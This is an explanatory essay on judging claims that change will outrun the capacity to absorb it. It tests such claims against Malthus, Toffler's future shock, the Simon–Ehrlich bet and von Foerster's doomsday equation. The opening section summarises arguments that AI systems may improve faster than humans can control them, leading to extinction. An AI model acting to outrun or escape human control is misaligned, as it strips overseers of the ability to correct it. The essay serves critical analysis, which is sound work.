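# How to Judge Claims That Change Will Outrun the Capacity to Absorb It

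## What these arguments claim and what they need to be true

An outpacing claim is a claim that change will exceed what some system can absorb, and that a break will follow. For a farm economy, the break may be a famine; for a human nervous system, an illness; for an ocean current, a shift in climate; and for a government, a loss of control. In these arguments, one quantity rises past the limit that another sets on how much of it the system can absorb.

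People have argued this way for more than two centuries. In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued in *Essay on Population* that population grows by multiplication and the food supply only by addition, so misery must hold population down. In 1970, Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* that people have a "limited capacity for change" and get sick when events overwhelm it. The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research greatly accelerate AI progress, becomes an outpacing claim when someone adds that the systems will improve faster than people can learn to control them.

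Gabe and Shimi (2026) apply the argument to society as a whole. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, an essay published on the blog Cognition Café on 12 November, they claim that society "has lost its ability to consistently absorb technological shocks". They argue that a new technology's destructive uses appear before its constructive ones, because breaking a thing takes far less energy than building or maintaining it. Each technology therefore brings a shock, which they define as a temporary period in which nobody yet knows how to handle its harmful uses. Laws, cultural norms and treaties have historically ended these periods. In the last few decades, they argue, technology has sped up while these institutions have become weaker and more rigid, so society absorbs less and less of the change. They conclude that human extinction is the default result if AI development continues as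 it has.

### Five premises

An argument of this kind needs all of the following to be true.

1. The rate of change keeps rising until it exceeds what the system can absorb.
2. The system's capacity does not keep up.
3. A real threshold exists, past which the system breaks down or changes state.
4. Crossing it does grave and lasting harm.
5. Past success at absorbing change does not carry over to this case.

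People who make these arguments usually spend most of their effort showing that the pressure is growing, because growth is easy to plot. But evidence of growth applies only to the quantity that was measured. Gabe and Shimi observe that measures of technological progress stay flat for most of history and shoot up from around 1850. After that, some keep growing faster and faster, while others, such as the speed of sending a message, saturate at a physical limit. "Technology is accelerating" is therefore true of some quantities and out of date for others, so anyone who claims that change will outpace absorption has to pick a quantity that is still climbing and will keep climbing for long enough.

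Capacity gets less attention, and it is where informed people disagree most about AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace of society's transformation more than progress in AI capabilities does. If they are right, the rate of change depends partly on the capacity to absorb it, because slow absorption also slows the change. A hospital that takes six years to adopt a diagnostic system, for example, spreads the disruption over those six years.

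Much of this dispute depends on what counts as the change. Laboratories can raise the capabilities of their newest models as fast as they are able, whatever hospitals do. Use in wards, courts and offices requires people's agreement, which slows adoption. But this gives little protection against uses that need nobody's agreement, such as a cyberattack. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and would make resilience central to managing AI risk, and they do not offer slow adoption as a reason for calm.

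The premises about a threshold and about grave harm are easy to confuse with the first two. Too much change may make things gradually worse without ever causing a collapse. Gabe and Shimi open with social media, industrially engineered junk food and AI as examples of technological damage. Obesity has harmed very many people, but the societies in which it spread have kept functioning. Extinction would be a collapse in the full sense. Evidence that institutions handled junk food badly therefore gives some support to the view that they are slow, but little to the view that a collapse is coming.

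People who make outpacing claims nearly always say or imply that change will "finally" be too much, which adds a premise about past success: people have coped with faster and faster change until now. If change really has been accelerating since about 1850, someone in 1900 or 1950 could also have made the first four premises sound plausible, and the record of coping since then is evidence that capacity tends to grow along with the pressure. Anyone who says "finally" therefore needs to explain what produced the earlier successes and why it is now missing.

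Gabe and Shimi do try to give one, and their own main example shows how much it has to carry. The nuclear shock was about as severe as a shock can be, since the first real application of the technology destroyed two cities. Yet in the eighty years since, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. They credit institutions with this. To get from there to their thesis they need institutions to have deteriorated since, or technology to have become too fast for institutions of the old quality, and they assert both. These are reasons of the right type, because each names a cause of past success and says that it has gone. They are also factual claims about treaties, legislatures and regulators, which someone could measure and might find to be wrong. (Eighty years without nuclear war is, besides, a single run of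 history. Competent institutions would leave such a record, and so would a good deal of luck.)

### The terms

Absorptive capacity is the amount of change per unit of time that a system can handle without lasting damage. It needs a unit, such as cases a year or new arrivals a month. Lasting damage excludes strain, delay and complaint, which nearly all change produces.

The crossing is the moment when the rate of change first exceeds absorptive capacity. Nothing has to break at that moment. A court that can close 1,000 cases a year but receives 1,010 has passed its crossing, and its users will notice only a slightly longer wait.

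A break requires a threshold, and there are two kinds, which call for different remedies. A level threshold is an amount of pressure beyond which a system changes state, however slowly the pressure builds. A shelf that collapses under its sixtieth book would have collapsed whether the owner filled it in a week or over a decade. A critical rate is a speed of change beyond which a system fails even if it passes no level threshold. A scuba diver can come up safely from thirty metres by rising slowly but can get decompression sickness by rising fast, even though the pressures at the bottom and the surface are the same in both ascents.

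A tipping point is a point past which a system moves by its own dynamics to a different state. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) describes the general belief that tipping happens when outside conditions reach a critical level. It also describes a less obvious possibility, that a system can tip when conditions change faster than a critical rate, even if they don't change by a large amount. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) models two populations that live together in a balance that shifts as their environment changes. The critical rate of environmental change is about 0.019 in the model's units. At a rate of 0.01, both populations follow the shifting balance and survive, but at 0.03 they fall behind it and both die out permanently.

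Real systems may not have a single critical rate of change. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), the theory gives one for a system in a steady state, but a system that cycles or fluctuates chaotically may have only a range of speeds over which tipping becomes more or less probable. This is compatible with claiming that a threshold exists, but probably not with naming an exact speed.

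If the danger is a critical rate of change, slowing down can remove it, and the system can reach the same end state unharmed. If the danger is a threshold level, slowing down only postpones the failure, unless people use the time to strengthen the system or to stop short of the threshold. People who call for slowing a technology down often don't say which danger they mean.

Lead time is the time needed to decide on more capacity and build it. It can be long even when everyone sees the need. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, twenty-three years after Hiroshima. A system that can expand a great deal can still fail because it expands too late.

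A past claim can also receive one of four verdicts. *Vindicated* means the break came. *Failed* means it did not come and no response to the warning explains its absence. *Averted* means action prompted by the warning prevented it. *Open* means it is too early to say, as with Gabe and Shimi's claim about AI. The break is absent in both failed and averted cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about who did what, and why. Without that evidence, defenders can call every failed claim averted, and critics can do the reverse.

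### A worked example

Suppose the amount of change that arrives each year, the inflow, starts at 100 units and grows 10% a year. The system can absorb 150 units a year at the start. If capacity stays at that level, the inflow exceeds it after a little more than four years. The table shows what happens if capacity grows in one of three ways.

| Year | Inflow | Capacity, adding 5 units a year | Capacity, growing 8% a year | Capacity, growing 10% a year |
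|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 177 | 180 | 238 | 266 |
| 7 | 195 | 185 | 257 | 292 |
| 22 | 814 | 260 | 815 | 1,221 |
| 23 | 895 | 265 | 881 | 1,343 |

If capacity grows by 5 units a year, the inflow overtakes it in the seventh year. If capacity grows by 8% a year, the crossing comes after about 22 years. If capacity grows by 10% a year, the crossing never comes, because capacity stays 50% larger than the inflow. The inflow is the same in all three cases, so a reader could not tell from a chart of the inflow alone, however steep, which outcome to expect.

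Malthus assumed that food supply grows by a fixed amount each year, and steady percentage growth always overtakes this kind of growth eventually. Adding 50 units a year instead of 5 would only delay the crossing to the thirtieth year. Much therefore depends on whether capacity grows by addition or by multiplication, and people often just assume one or the other.

Where both quantities grow by a percentage, a short formula gives the date. Write *g* for the yearly growth of the inflow and *c* for the yearly growth of capacity. The number of years until the crossing is then

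ln(150/100) ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *c*)).

The numerator is the initial headroom, and the denominator depends only on the ratio between the two growth factors. With *g* at 10% and *c* at 8%, the result is 22 years. Either raising *c* to 9% or lowering *g* to 9% doubles it to 44 years. An error of one percentage point in capacity growth therefore moves the date as far as the same error in inflow growth. A forecaster who has studied the inflow for years but guessed at the capacity can still get the date badly wrong.

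The timing of the capacity response also matters. Suppose that capacity stays at 150 until managers order an expansion, and that they do so when the inflow reaches 90% of capacity. They would place the order a little after the third year, about thirteen months before the inflow exceeds capacity. If the expansion takes five years to open, the inflow will exceed capacity for almost four years and reach 217 units by the opening. An expansion of 40 units would have looked generous when it was ordered, but it would raise capacity to only 190.

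The arithmetic assumes that the inflow keeps growing by 10%, although it might level off in year five. It also can't show how serious the consequences are once inflow exceeds capacity. In the seventh year of the slowest case, the inflow is 195 and the capacity 185. That excess of ten units could mean a queue or a catastrophe, depending on what the system is, where its thresholds lie and how it behaves under overload.

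The checks run in this order, since each one relies on answers from those before it:

1. State the claim so that it could prove false.
2. Check whether the growth will last until it reaches the limit.
3. Check whether capacity grows in response, and how long that takes.
4. Check whether speed alone can break the system.
5. Check whether anyone can locate the threshold and put a date on it.
6. Work out what happens once the inflow exceeds capacity.
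7. Compare the claim with past warnings and their verdicts.
8. Turn the answers into a probability and a decision.

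## First, state the claim so that it could prove false

The claim "change is outrunning our ability to cope" can't be proved false as it stands. If people seem to be managing, a defender can say the breakdown is still coming, and if they seem unhappy, that it has begun. A testable version needs a rate of change and a capacity to absorb it, both measured in the same units, along with a named place or population, a date, and an outcome that would count against the claim.

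People most often forget to measure the change and the capacity to absorb it in the same units. Nobody can say whether 300,000 patents a year exceed a worker's ability to retrain in eighteen months, because the figures measure different things. A court's new cases and the cases it can decide are both counted per year, so they can be compared. The claim also needs a date, so that its defenders can't postpone the test forever, and a named population, so that they can't point to whichever group happens to be suffering. The predicted outcome must be written down in advance, because almost any later trouble can look like confirmation.

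A claim that lacks these things may still be true, but it can't earn a verdict.

### Future shock

Toffler defined future shock as the physical and psychological distress that people suffer when change overloads their bodies' ability to adapt and their ability to make decisions. He believed research could discover how much change a person can take. He named a population, the citizens of the richest and most technologically advanced countries, and a rough period, the three decades before 2000, which is more than many such claims offer. But he gave no figure for the limit or for how fast people were approaching it.

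The outcome he predicted was also very broad. The symptoms ranged from anxiety, hostility to helpful authority and senseless violence to physical illness, depression and apathy, and it is hard to think of a large society without them. In his introduction he asked readers to put "probably" in front of every "will" and to take his dates loosely, and he added that a theory can be useful without being right. He wrote that some of his facts would be out of date by publication and counted this as support for his thesis about the speed of change.

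Toffler described laboratory work that meets the requirement about units. In his illustration, a factory worker presses a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, the worker starts to miss blocks and finally gives up. The rate and the capacity are both measured in blocks per minute, and an experimenter can find the speed at which performance collapses. To apply this to society, Toffler would have needed counts of the decisions that ordinary life demanded in 1970 and in some earlier year, but he had no such counts.

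To measure change in whole lives, he relied on a questionnaire that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes how Holmes and Rahe built it. They asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each event on a list requires, compared with marriage. The averages became "life change units": 100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage, 11 for a minor violation of the law. A person's score is the total for all the events in a period such as the past year, including welcome ones. Rahe later found that people who scored about 150 tended to stay healthy for the next twelve months, while those who fell ill had typically scored above 300.

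Toffler's best evidence came from the US Navy. In 1967 Rahe and a colleague, Ransom Arthur, gave a version of the questionnaire to some 3,000 men on three cruisers about to spend six months at sea, then checked the ships' medical records. The 10% of men with the highest scores had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the lowest. The design was good because the researchers collected the scores before the illnesses occurred and did not rely on the men's memories of being ill.

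Later researchers kept finding a small link between life change and health. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, reported that correlations between the two usually fell between .20 and .30. Squaring these correlations shows that 4 to 9% of the differences in health between people went with differences in life change. Thoits (2010), in *Stress and Health*, reviewed the research of the following decades and gave a range of .10 to .35 for unwelcome events and psychological distress, or 1 to 12% when squared. Rahe and Arthur themselves became more cautious, noting in *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976) that about 30% of the people with very high scores in the early Seattle studies had not fallen ill in the following year.

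These figures do not contradict the Navy result. *Social Supports and Stress as Predictors of Illness* (McKay, Blake and colleagues, 1985) found that men with more stressful change than average had 1.6 times the risk of illness of men with less. Suppose 32% of the first group and 20% of the second fall ill, in groups of equal size. The correlation is only about .14, and the score accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in illness. Twelve extra cases per hundred people would still matter a great deal to a health service, but they would be far from showing a limit beyond which people break down.

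A more serious problem for Toffler is that he blamed change itself, while the harm seems to come mostly from misfortune. Johnson and Sarason cite work in which unwelcome events were associated with depression, tension and similar problems, while welcome ones showed no consistent link. Thoits reports that bad situations that don't change, such as having too little money for the monthly bills or bad relations with coworkers, correlate with distress at .35 to .46, more strongly than events do. However, Wallace and colleagues describe a Florida study in which the full list of events predicted symptoms better than the unwelcome ones alone.

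The questionnaire also mixes causes with effects. Johnson and Sarason cite one count in which as many as 29 of the 42 events on an early version, such as changed sleeping habits, could be symptoms or results of illness. Other researchers still found a link when they counted only events outside the person's control, so this mixing can't fully explain the link. Newer studies with larger samples often measure something else. Lorem, Lillevoll and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the association between stressful life events and the risk of myocardial infarction*, followed more than 20,000 people in the Norwegian city of Tromsø. Each additional stressful event was associated with a 6% higher risk of a heart attack and a 14% higher risk of death. But their list contained events such as violence, sexual abuse and childhood neglect, which people recalled from their whole lives, so the study is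 evidence about trauma and has little to do with the pace of change.

### Had the pace of change risen?

Toffler assumed that ordinary lives were changing faster and faster. He devoted a chapter to the "new nomads" who moved repeatedly, and a change of residence is on the Holmes–Rahe scale of life events. According to the U.S. Census Bureau (2015), 20.2% of Americans moved in 1947–48 and around 16% a year in the late 1990s, at the end of Toffler's three decades. In 2021 the rate was 8.4%, according to the bureau's *Pandemic Did Not Disrupt Decline in Rate of People Moving* (2022).

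Change in work did not speed up as predicted either. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured how quickly each occupation's share of American employment rose or fell. They found less disruption between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period back to 1880. The major upheaval, the movement out of farming, came before Toffler wrote. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1880, and Deming and colleagues date the movement out of it to the years up to 1960. The slower period may now be over, since in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025) the same economists described the labour market since the pandemic as changing very rapidly, though they left open whether that would last.

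Neither series covers everything Toffler had in mind. The occupational figures don't capture a secretary's switch from typewriter to email in the same job, and neither series counts messages or choices. But a defender who turns to those measures after seeing these results is choosing the test to fit the answer. A defender could even cite the fall in moving as support, because Toffler lists withdrawal as a symptom. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives more ordinary reasons for the fall, including an ageing population, couples with two careers, and homeowners who don't want to lose a cheap mortgage.

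Some of the thesis can still be tested. Researchers could ask whether illness rises with the number of changes after separating out misfortunes, lasting strains and symptoms. They could also look for the limit itself. In an early study of 88 physicians that Johnson and Sarason describe, 9% of those with scores below 150 reported a change in health over the next nine months, compared with a quarter of those between 150 and 250 and roughly half of those above. That pattern fits either a limit or a steady rise. Researchers could also give the questionnaire to a random sample every few years to see whether scores rise. Wallace and colleagues have made this easier by having 540 mostly British adults rate the events again and keeping the new version comparable with the old. The new weights were higher than those of 1967 but broadly in line with them. Toffler's claim that society faces "massive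 adaptational breakdown" cannot be tested, because he never described what the absence of such a breakdown would look like.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had forecast mass famine in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, submitted a prediction to a test he could lose. The economist Julian Simon had publicly offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials whose prices governments did not control, including grain and oil, would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials. He and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

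Ehrlich and Simon notionally bought $200 worth of each of five metals at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The terms slightly favoured Ehrlich, because he could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket of five metals had lost almost 58% of its real value while the world's population grew by about 850 million. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the annual average prices of all five had fallen, tin and tungsten by more than 60% and copper by around 20%. Nickel and chromium had fallen only a little, and both would have shown a rise if the bet had ended a year earlier.

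Simon and Ehrlich both had reasons to accept prices as the measure. If population growth exhausts a resource faster than people can find more of it, buyers should bid up what is left. Simon agreed, but he expected the higher price to make people search for new deposits, substitutes and thriftier methods until the material became cheaper than before the shortage, as The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes him. The two men therefore predicted opposite movements in a published price that neither could influence. Their bet had a quantity, a market, a date and, for each side, an outcome that would count against it.

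Even so, the bet was a poor test, mainly because ten years is too short. Simon's challenge and Ehrlich's argument were both about the long run. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) note that the business cycle, political upheaval in producing countries, cartels, speculation and inflation expectations also move commodity prices within a decade. They reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for Ehrlich.

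Other reruns gave different results. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier one in which Simon won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as the century as a whole. Our World in Data scored each metal separately and got a roughly even split. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that Simon would also have won the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities, so he was lucky in the decade more than in Ehrlich's choice of metals.

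The figure of 61.6% is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. Most of the 99 periods overlap (1950–1960 shares nine years with 1951–1961), and the record holds only about ten separate decades. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. The record also ends in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices, and the periods ending that year were Ehrlich's best.

One decade of prices could have settled little. Suppose Ehrlich was right that scarcity was pushing real prices up, by 1% a year or about 10% a decade, and that other factors typically moved the ten-year price up or down by 40%. Ehrlich would then have won about 60% of ten-year bets, against 50% if scarcity had no effect. Simon had about a 40% chance of winning if Ehrlich was right and a 50% chance if scarcity had no effect, so his win should have moved an undecided observer only slightly towards him. Over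 a century, the same 1% a year would multiply the price by 2.7, which would be much easier to detect.

### What a price can show about scarcity

Long-run prices are much better evidence, and they favour Simon. Prices respond to the gap between demand and the capacity to meet it. Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals, with the possible exception of chromium, are not much different today from 1900. Meanwhile, the world's yearly output of copper has grown 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold. The capacity to supply these metals has therefore kept up with demand for more than a century without a lasting rise in price.

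Price is less useful as a guide to what is left in the ground. Cato Unbound cites the economist Richard Norgaard's point that prices reflect what investors believe more than long-term physical scarcity. If buyers are wrong about future supplies, the price will be wrong too. Counting reserves avoids some of this trouble but creates other problems. The Hoover Institution gives the example of iron ore. World reserves were 19 billion tons in 1950. Mines produced 37.6 billion tons over the next fifty years, yet reserves in 2000 stood at 140 billion tons. Reserves could grow because the term covers only deposits that people have found and can mine at a profit, which are a small part of what the Earth contains.

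Prices also leave out damage that nobody has to pay for. A smelter that poisons a river without penalty can sell its copper more cheaply than one that cleans its waste. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, reports that Ehrlich would have preferred to bet on some environmental measure. After losing, Ehrlich called the price of metals a minor point and said that the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impacts worried him most. The bet did not test that outpacing claim. But Ehrlich had accepted the bet and picked the metals himself, so he had little reason to complain that Simon had imposed the wrong test.

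The two men never agreed on terms for a second bet. Simon proposed measures that included food supply and life expectancy, and Bet On It's *Truth Serum* finds that he would have lost on only one of his measures, the rate of skin cancer. People can live longer while the environment gets worse, so each man could have won on his own measures without refuting the other.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Toffler's readers might have agreed that "life is changing so fast that people will soon be unable to cope." The table replaces each part of that sentence with a more specific one. The numbers are illustrative, and someone else might reasonably choose others, provided they do so before seeing the results.

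| Vague wording | What it lacks | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Life is changing" | A rate | Life change units per adult per year, with fixed weights and without events that may be symptoms of illness |
| "so fast that" | A capacity in the same units | The yearly score at which the risk of serious illness in the next year is double the risk of people who score below 150 |
| "people" | A population | Adults in the United Kingdom, from a random sample of 10,000 every year |
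| "will soon" | A date | By the end of 2036 |
| "be unable to cope" | An outcome | The share of adults above that score has doubled since 2027, and the share who are seriously ill in a given year has risen by a quarter |

The new claim is that by the end of 2036, the share of British adults who go through more change in a year than the limit allows will be double what it was in 2027, and serious illness will have risen by a quarter. This claim can fail in several ways. If researchers find no score at which the risk doubles, the limit doesn't exist in the form claimed, and we can reject the claim without waiting for 2036. If the share above the limit stays flat, the premise about the pace of change was wrong. If that share doubles but illness does not rise, people can absorb more change than the claim allowed. If illness rises but scores do not, the rise in illness would need another explanation.

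The replacement claim is narrower than the original, and a defender may feel that it misses the point. It is best to find out before the survey starts, by asking both sides whether they would change their minds if the number contradicted them. If someone had asked Ehrlich in 1980 whether cheaper tungsten would make him less worried about the planet, he would probably have said no.

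## Check whether the growth will last until the limit is reached

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, November 1960), published in *Science*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. Extended into the future, the formula gave an infinite population late in 2026, and the article's title set the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion.

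Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues claimed that population growth would outrun the available space, not the food supply. They argued that technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, but they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death".

### How a formula reaches infinity

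A population that grows by a steady percentage never becomes infinite. At 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years for as long as the growth lasts. Von Foerster and colleagues thought human growth was different because the percentage rises as the population grows. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete for food, but people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards that keep numbers low.

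With *N* for the population and *t* for the year, the idea is

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*).

The left side is the number of people added per year. Dividing both sides by *N* gives the growth rate, *aN*^*k*. If *k* is zero, that rate is constant and the growth is exponential. If *k* is greater than zero, the rate rises with the population. Collecting *N* on one side and integrating gives

1/*N*^*k* = *ak*(*t*₀ − *t*),

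where *t*₀ is a date that depends on the starting population. The right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t*₀, and 1/*N*^*k* can be zero only if *N* is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. When *k* is 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve: once between 100 and 50 years before *t*₀, again by 25 years before, and so on. (People who expect AI systems to speed up AI research rely on a similar feedback.)

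The population estimates gave a *k* of about 1.01 and the formula

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.990.

The table sets its results beside rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

### The joke and the serious part

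The exact day was chosen as a joke. The fit put *t*₀ at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. According to a *Science* news report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked through the middle of that span for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. The 1960 paper has other, similar jokes. It runs the formula backwards to find when the population was one, and dates this "Adam" to 200 billion years ago, well before any astronomer's date for the start of the universe.

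Von Foerster and his coauthors were serious about birth control. They end the article by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculate that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. The forecast is also conditional. According to the subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. The arithmetic was sound under that condition, so readers needed to check whether such growth would continue.

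### Thirty years of good predictions

For a long time, world population seemed to keep up with the formula. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported there that world population was "still ahead of schedule", a phrase from a title listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The table is consistent with both checks, since the world had more people in 1975 and 1987 than the formula required. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), dates the formula's failure to around 1993.

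The formula's totals therefore passed every test for more than thirty years before they failed, and within another thirty years they were wrong by a factor of twelve. Their earlier accuracy meant only that growth had not yet slowed enough to pull the actual total below the formula's curve.

Checking the growth rate would have given an earlier warning. Between 1960 and 1975, the real population grew by about a third, while the formula's grew by 29%. Between 1975 and 1987, the real population grew by a quarter, while the formula's grew by 30%. So in 1987 the population was still larger than the formula predicted, but its growth had already fallen below the predicted rate. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that percentage growth peaked in the 1960s, around the time the formula was published. A total is the sum of all past growth, so it can stay on a curve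 for decades after the process that produced the curve has changed.

### What broke the formula

People began to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues started from births and deaths, but then replaced the difference between the two with a quantity that depended only on the number of people, so their formula couldn't account for couples who could afford a fifth child but didn't want one. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen makes the same criticism in Gibbs's article.

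Demographers call the wider change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Birth rates follow, often decades later, and the population grows very fast in between. Much of the world was at that stage in 1960. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, warns against extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha replies that von Foerster knew this and was making fun of such extrapolation. Both can be right, because the formula fails for the reason Birchenall gives even if von Foerster meant it as satire.

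*Failed* seems a better verdict on this forecast than *averted*. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), which is close to the cut proposed in the 1960 paper. Some governments, notably those of China and India, did press people to have smaller families out of a similar worry. But birth rates also fell steeply in countries such as Brazil, whose government set no target for reducing births, and few of the parents concerned can have read *Science*.

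### A peak in 2030?

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko fits the curve again with data up to 2023. He plots 1/*N* instead of *N*, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line falling to zero. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, which would mean an infinite population. After 2000, the points bend away above the line. Yakovenko therefore projects that the population will instead peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

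The new fit also weakens the 1960 article's claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. Yakovenko finds that population followed a much slower curve until about 1700, which would have reached infinity in 3130. Someone who extrapolated that curve in 1690 would have predicted doomsday eleven centuries after 2026. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If so, the two-thousand-year trend was two trends with different causes, and the second was only about 260 years old when von Foerster extended it.

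Yakovenko's predicted peak in 2030 is hard to believe. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that the UN expects the population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline. Yakovenko's own data give 8.06 billion for 2023, and the world has been adding roughly 70 million people a year, enough to pass 8.23 billion by about the end of 2025. For growth to stop by 2030, yearly births would have to fall within four years from around 130 million to around 60 million, the current number of deaths. So many people are now young that births will exceed deaths for some time even if each woman has only two children. Yakovenko's curve doesn't account for age, so it can't show this delay. It avoids the infinite population that von Foerster's formula predicts, but it still predicts people's choices from the shape of a line.

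The UN's date may still be too late. In *New Research*, the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) describes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project a peak of 9 billion people in 2056. They find fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any. Yakovenko notes that the UN itself has been lowering its forecasts and moving the peak earlier. A peak in the second half of this century, or a little before, therefore looks much more likely than one in 2030.

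### Telling growth curves apart

Three kinds of growth can look alike at the start. They differ in what happens to the percentage growth rate as the quantity gets larger.

| Growth | Equation | Percentage rate | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d*N*/d*t* = *rN* | Stays the same | Keeps growing, never infinite |
| Hyperbolic | d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*) | Rises | Infinite at a finite date |
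| S-shaped (logistic) | d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*M*) | Falls towards zero | Levels off at a ceiling, *M* |

An S-curve looks exponential while *N* is small, because *N*/*M* is then close to zero and the ceiling has almost no effect. Suppose something starts at 1 unit and grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The next table shows its growth with no ceiling, a ceiling of 1,000 and a ceiling of 100.

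| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 55 | 52 | 36 |
| 60 | 403 | 288 | 80 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 749 | 97 |

After twenty years the highest and lowest figures differ by 6%, less than the typical error in von Foerster's fit, but by year 80 they differ by a factor of thirty. In practice an analyst doesn't know the underlying growth rate either, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential curve with a rate of 9.7% stays within 1.5% of the curve with a ceiling of 100 for the first twenty years, so even very accurate data would hardly separate them. The ceiling starts to show clearly only when growth has visibly slowed. The yearly increase peaks at half the ceiling, which the curve reaches in year 46 with the lower ceiling and year 69 with the higher.

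Real population totals can also fit widely different infinity dates. Yakovenko describes an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population figures up to 2000. All three gave decent fits with only small changes to the exponent. Forty years after the 1960 article, researchers still couldn't use the totals to narrow the date to within two decades, and by then the growth rate had been falling for thirty years. A chart of percentage growth against size is more useful than a chart of totals, although it also shows a slowdown only after the slowdown has started.

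### Growth that outlasts its critics

Even so, a steep curve isn't necessarily about to flatten. Demographers attacked the 1960 article at once, objecting among other things that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right that the growth it described could not continue. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted by Slashdot. But world population stayed ahead of the formula for another thirty years, and through the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than most demographers' projections, bdnews24 reports.

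Dorn was right that the trend would end but far off about when. The objection about pregnancy shows how that can happen. The formula's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the spring of 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. A limit that remote proves that the growth must stop eventually, but it doesn't help us judge whether the growth will stop before it does harm. The same is true of the argument that nothing grows forever, since it applies even to trends that will continue for another fifty years.

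### Three questions about the drivers

Besides studying the curve, both sides needed to ask what was driving the growth, what each driver depended on, and when that would run out.

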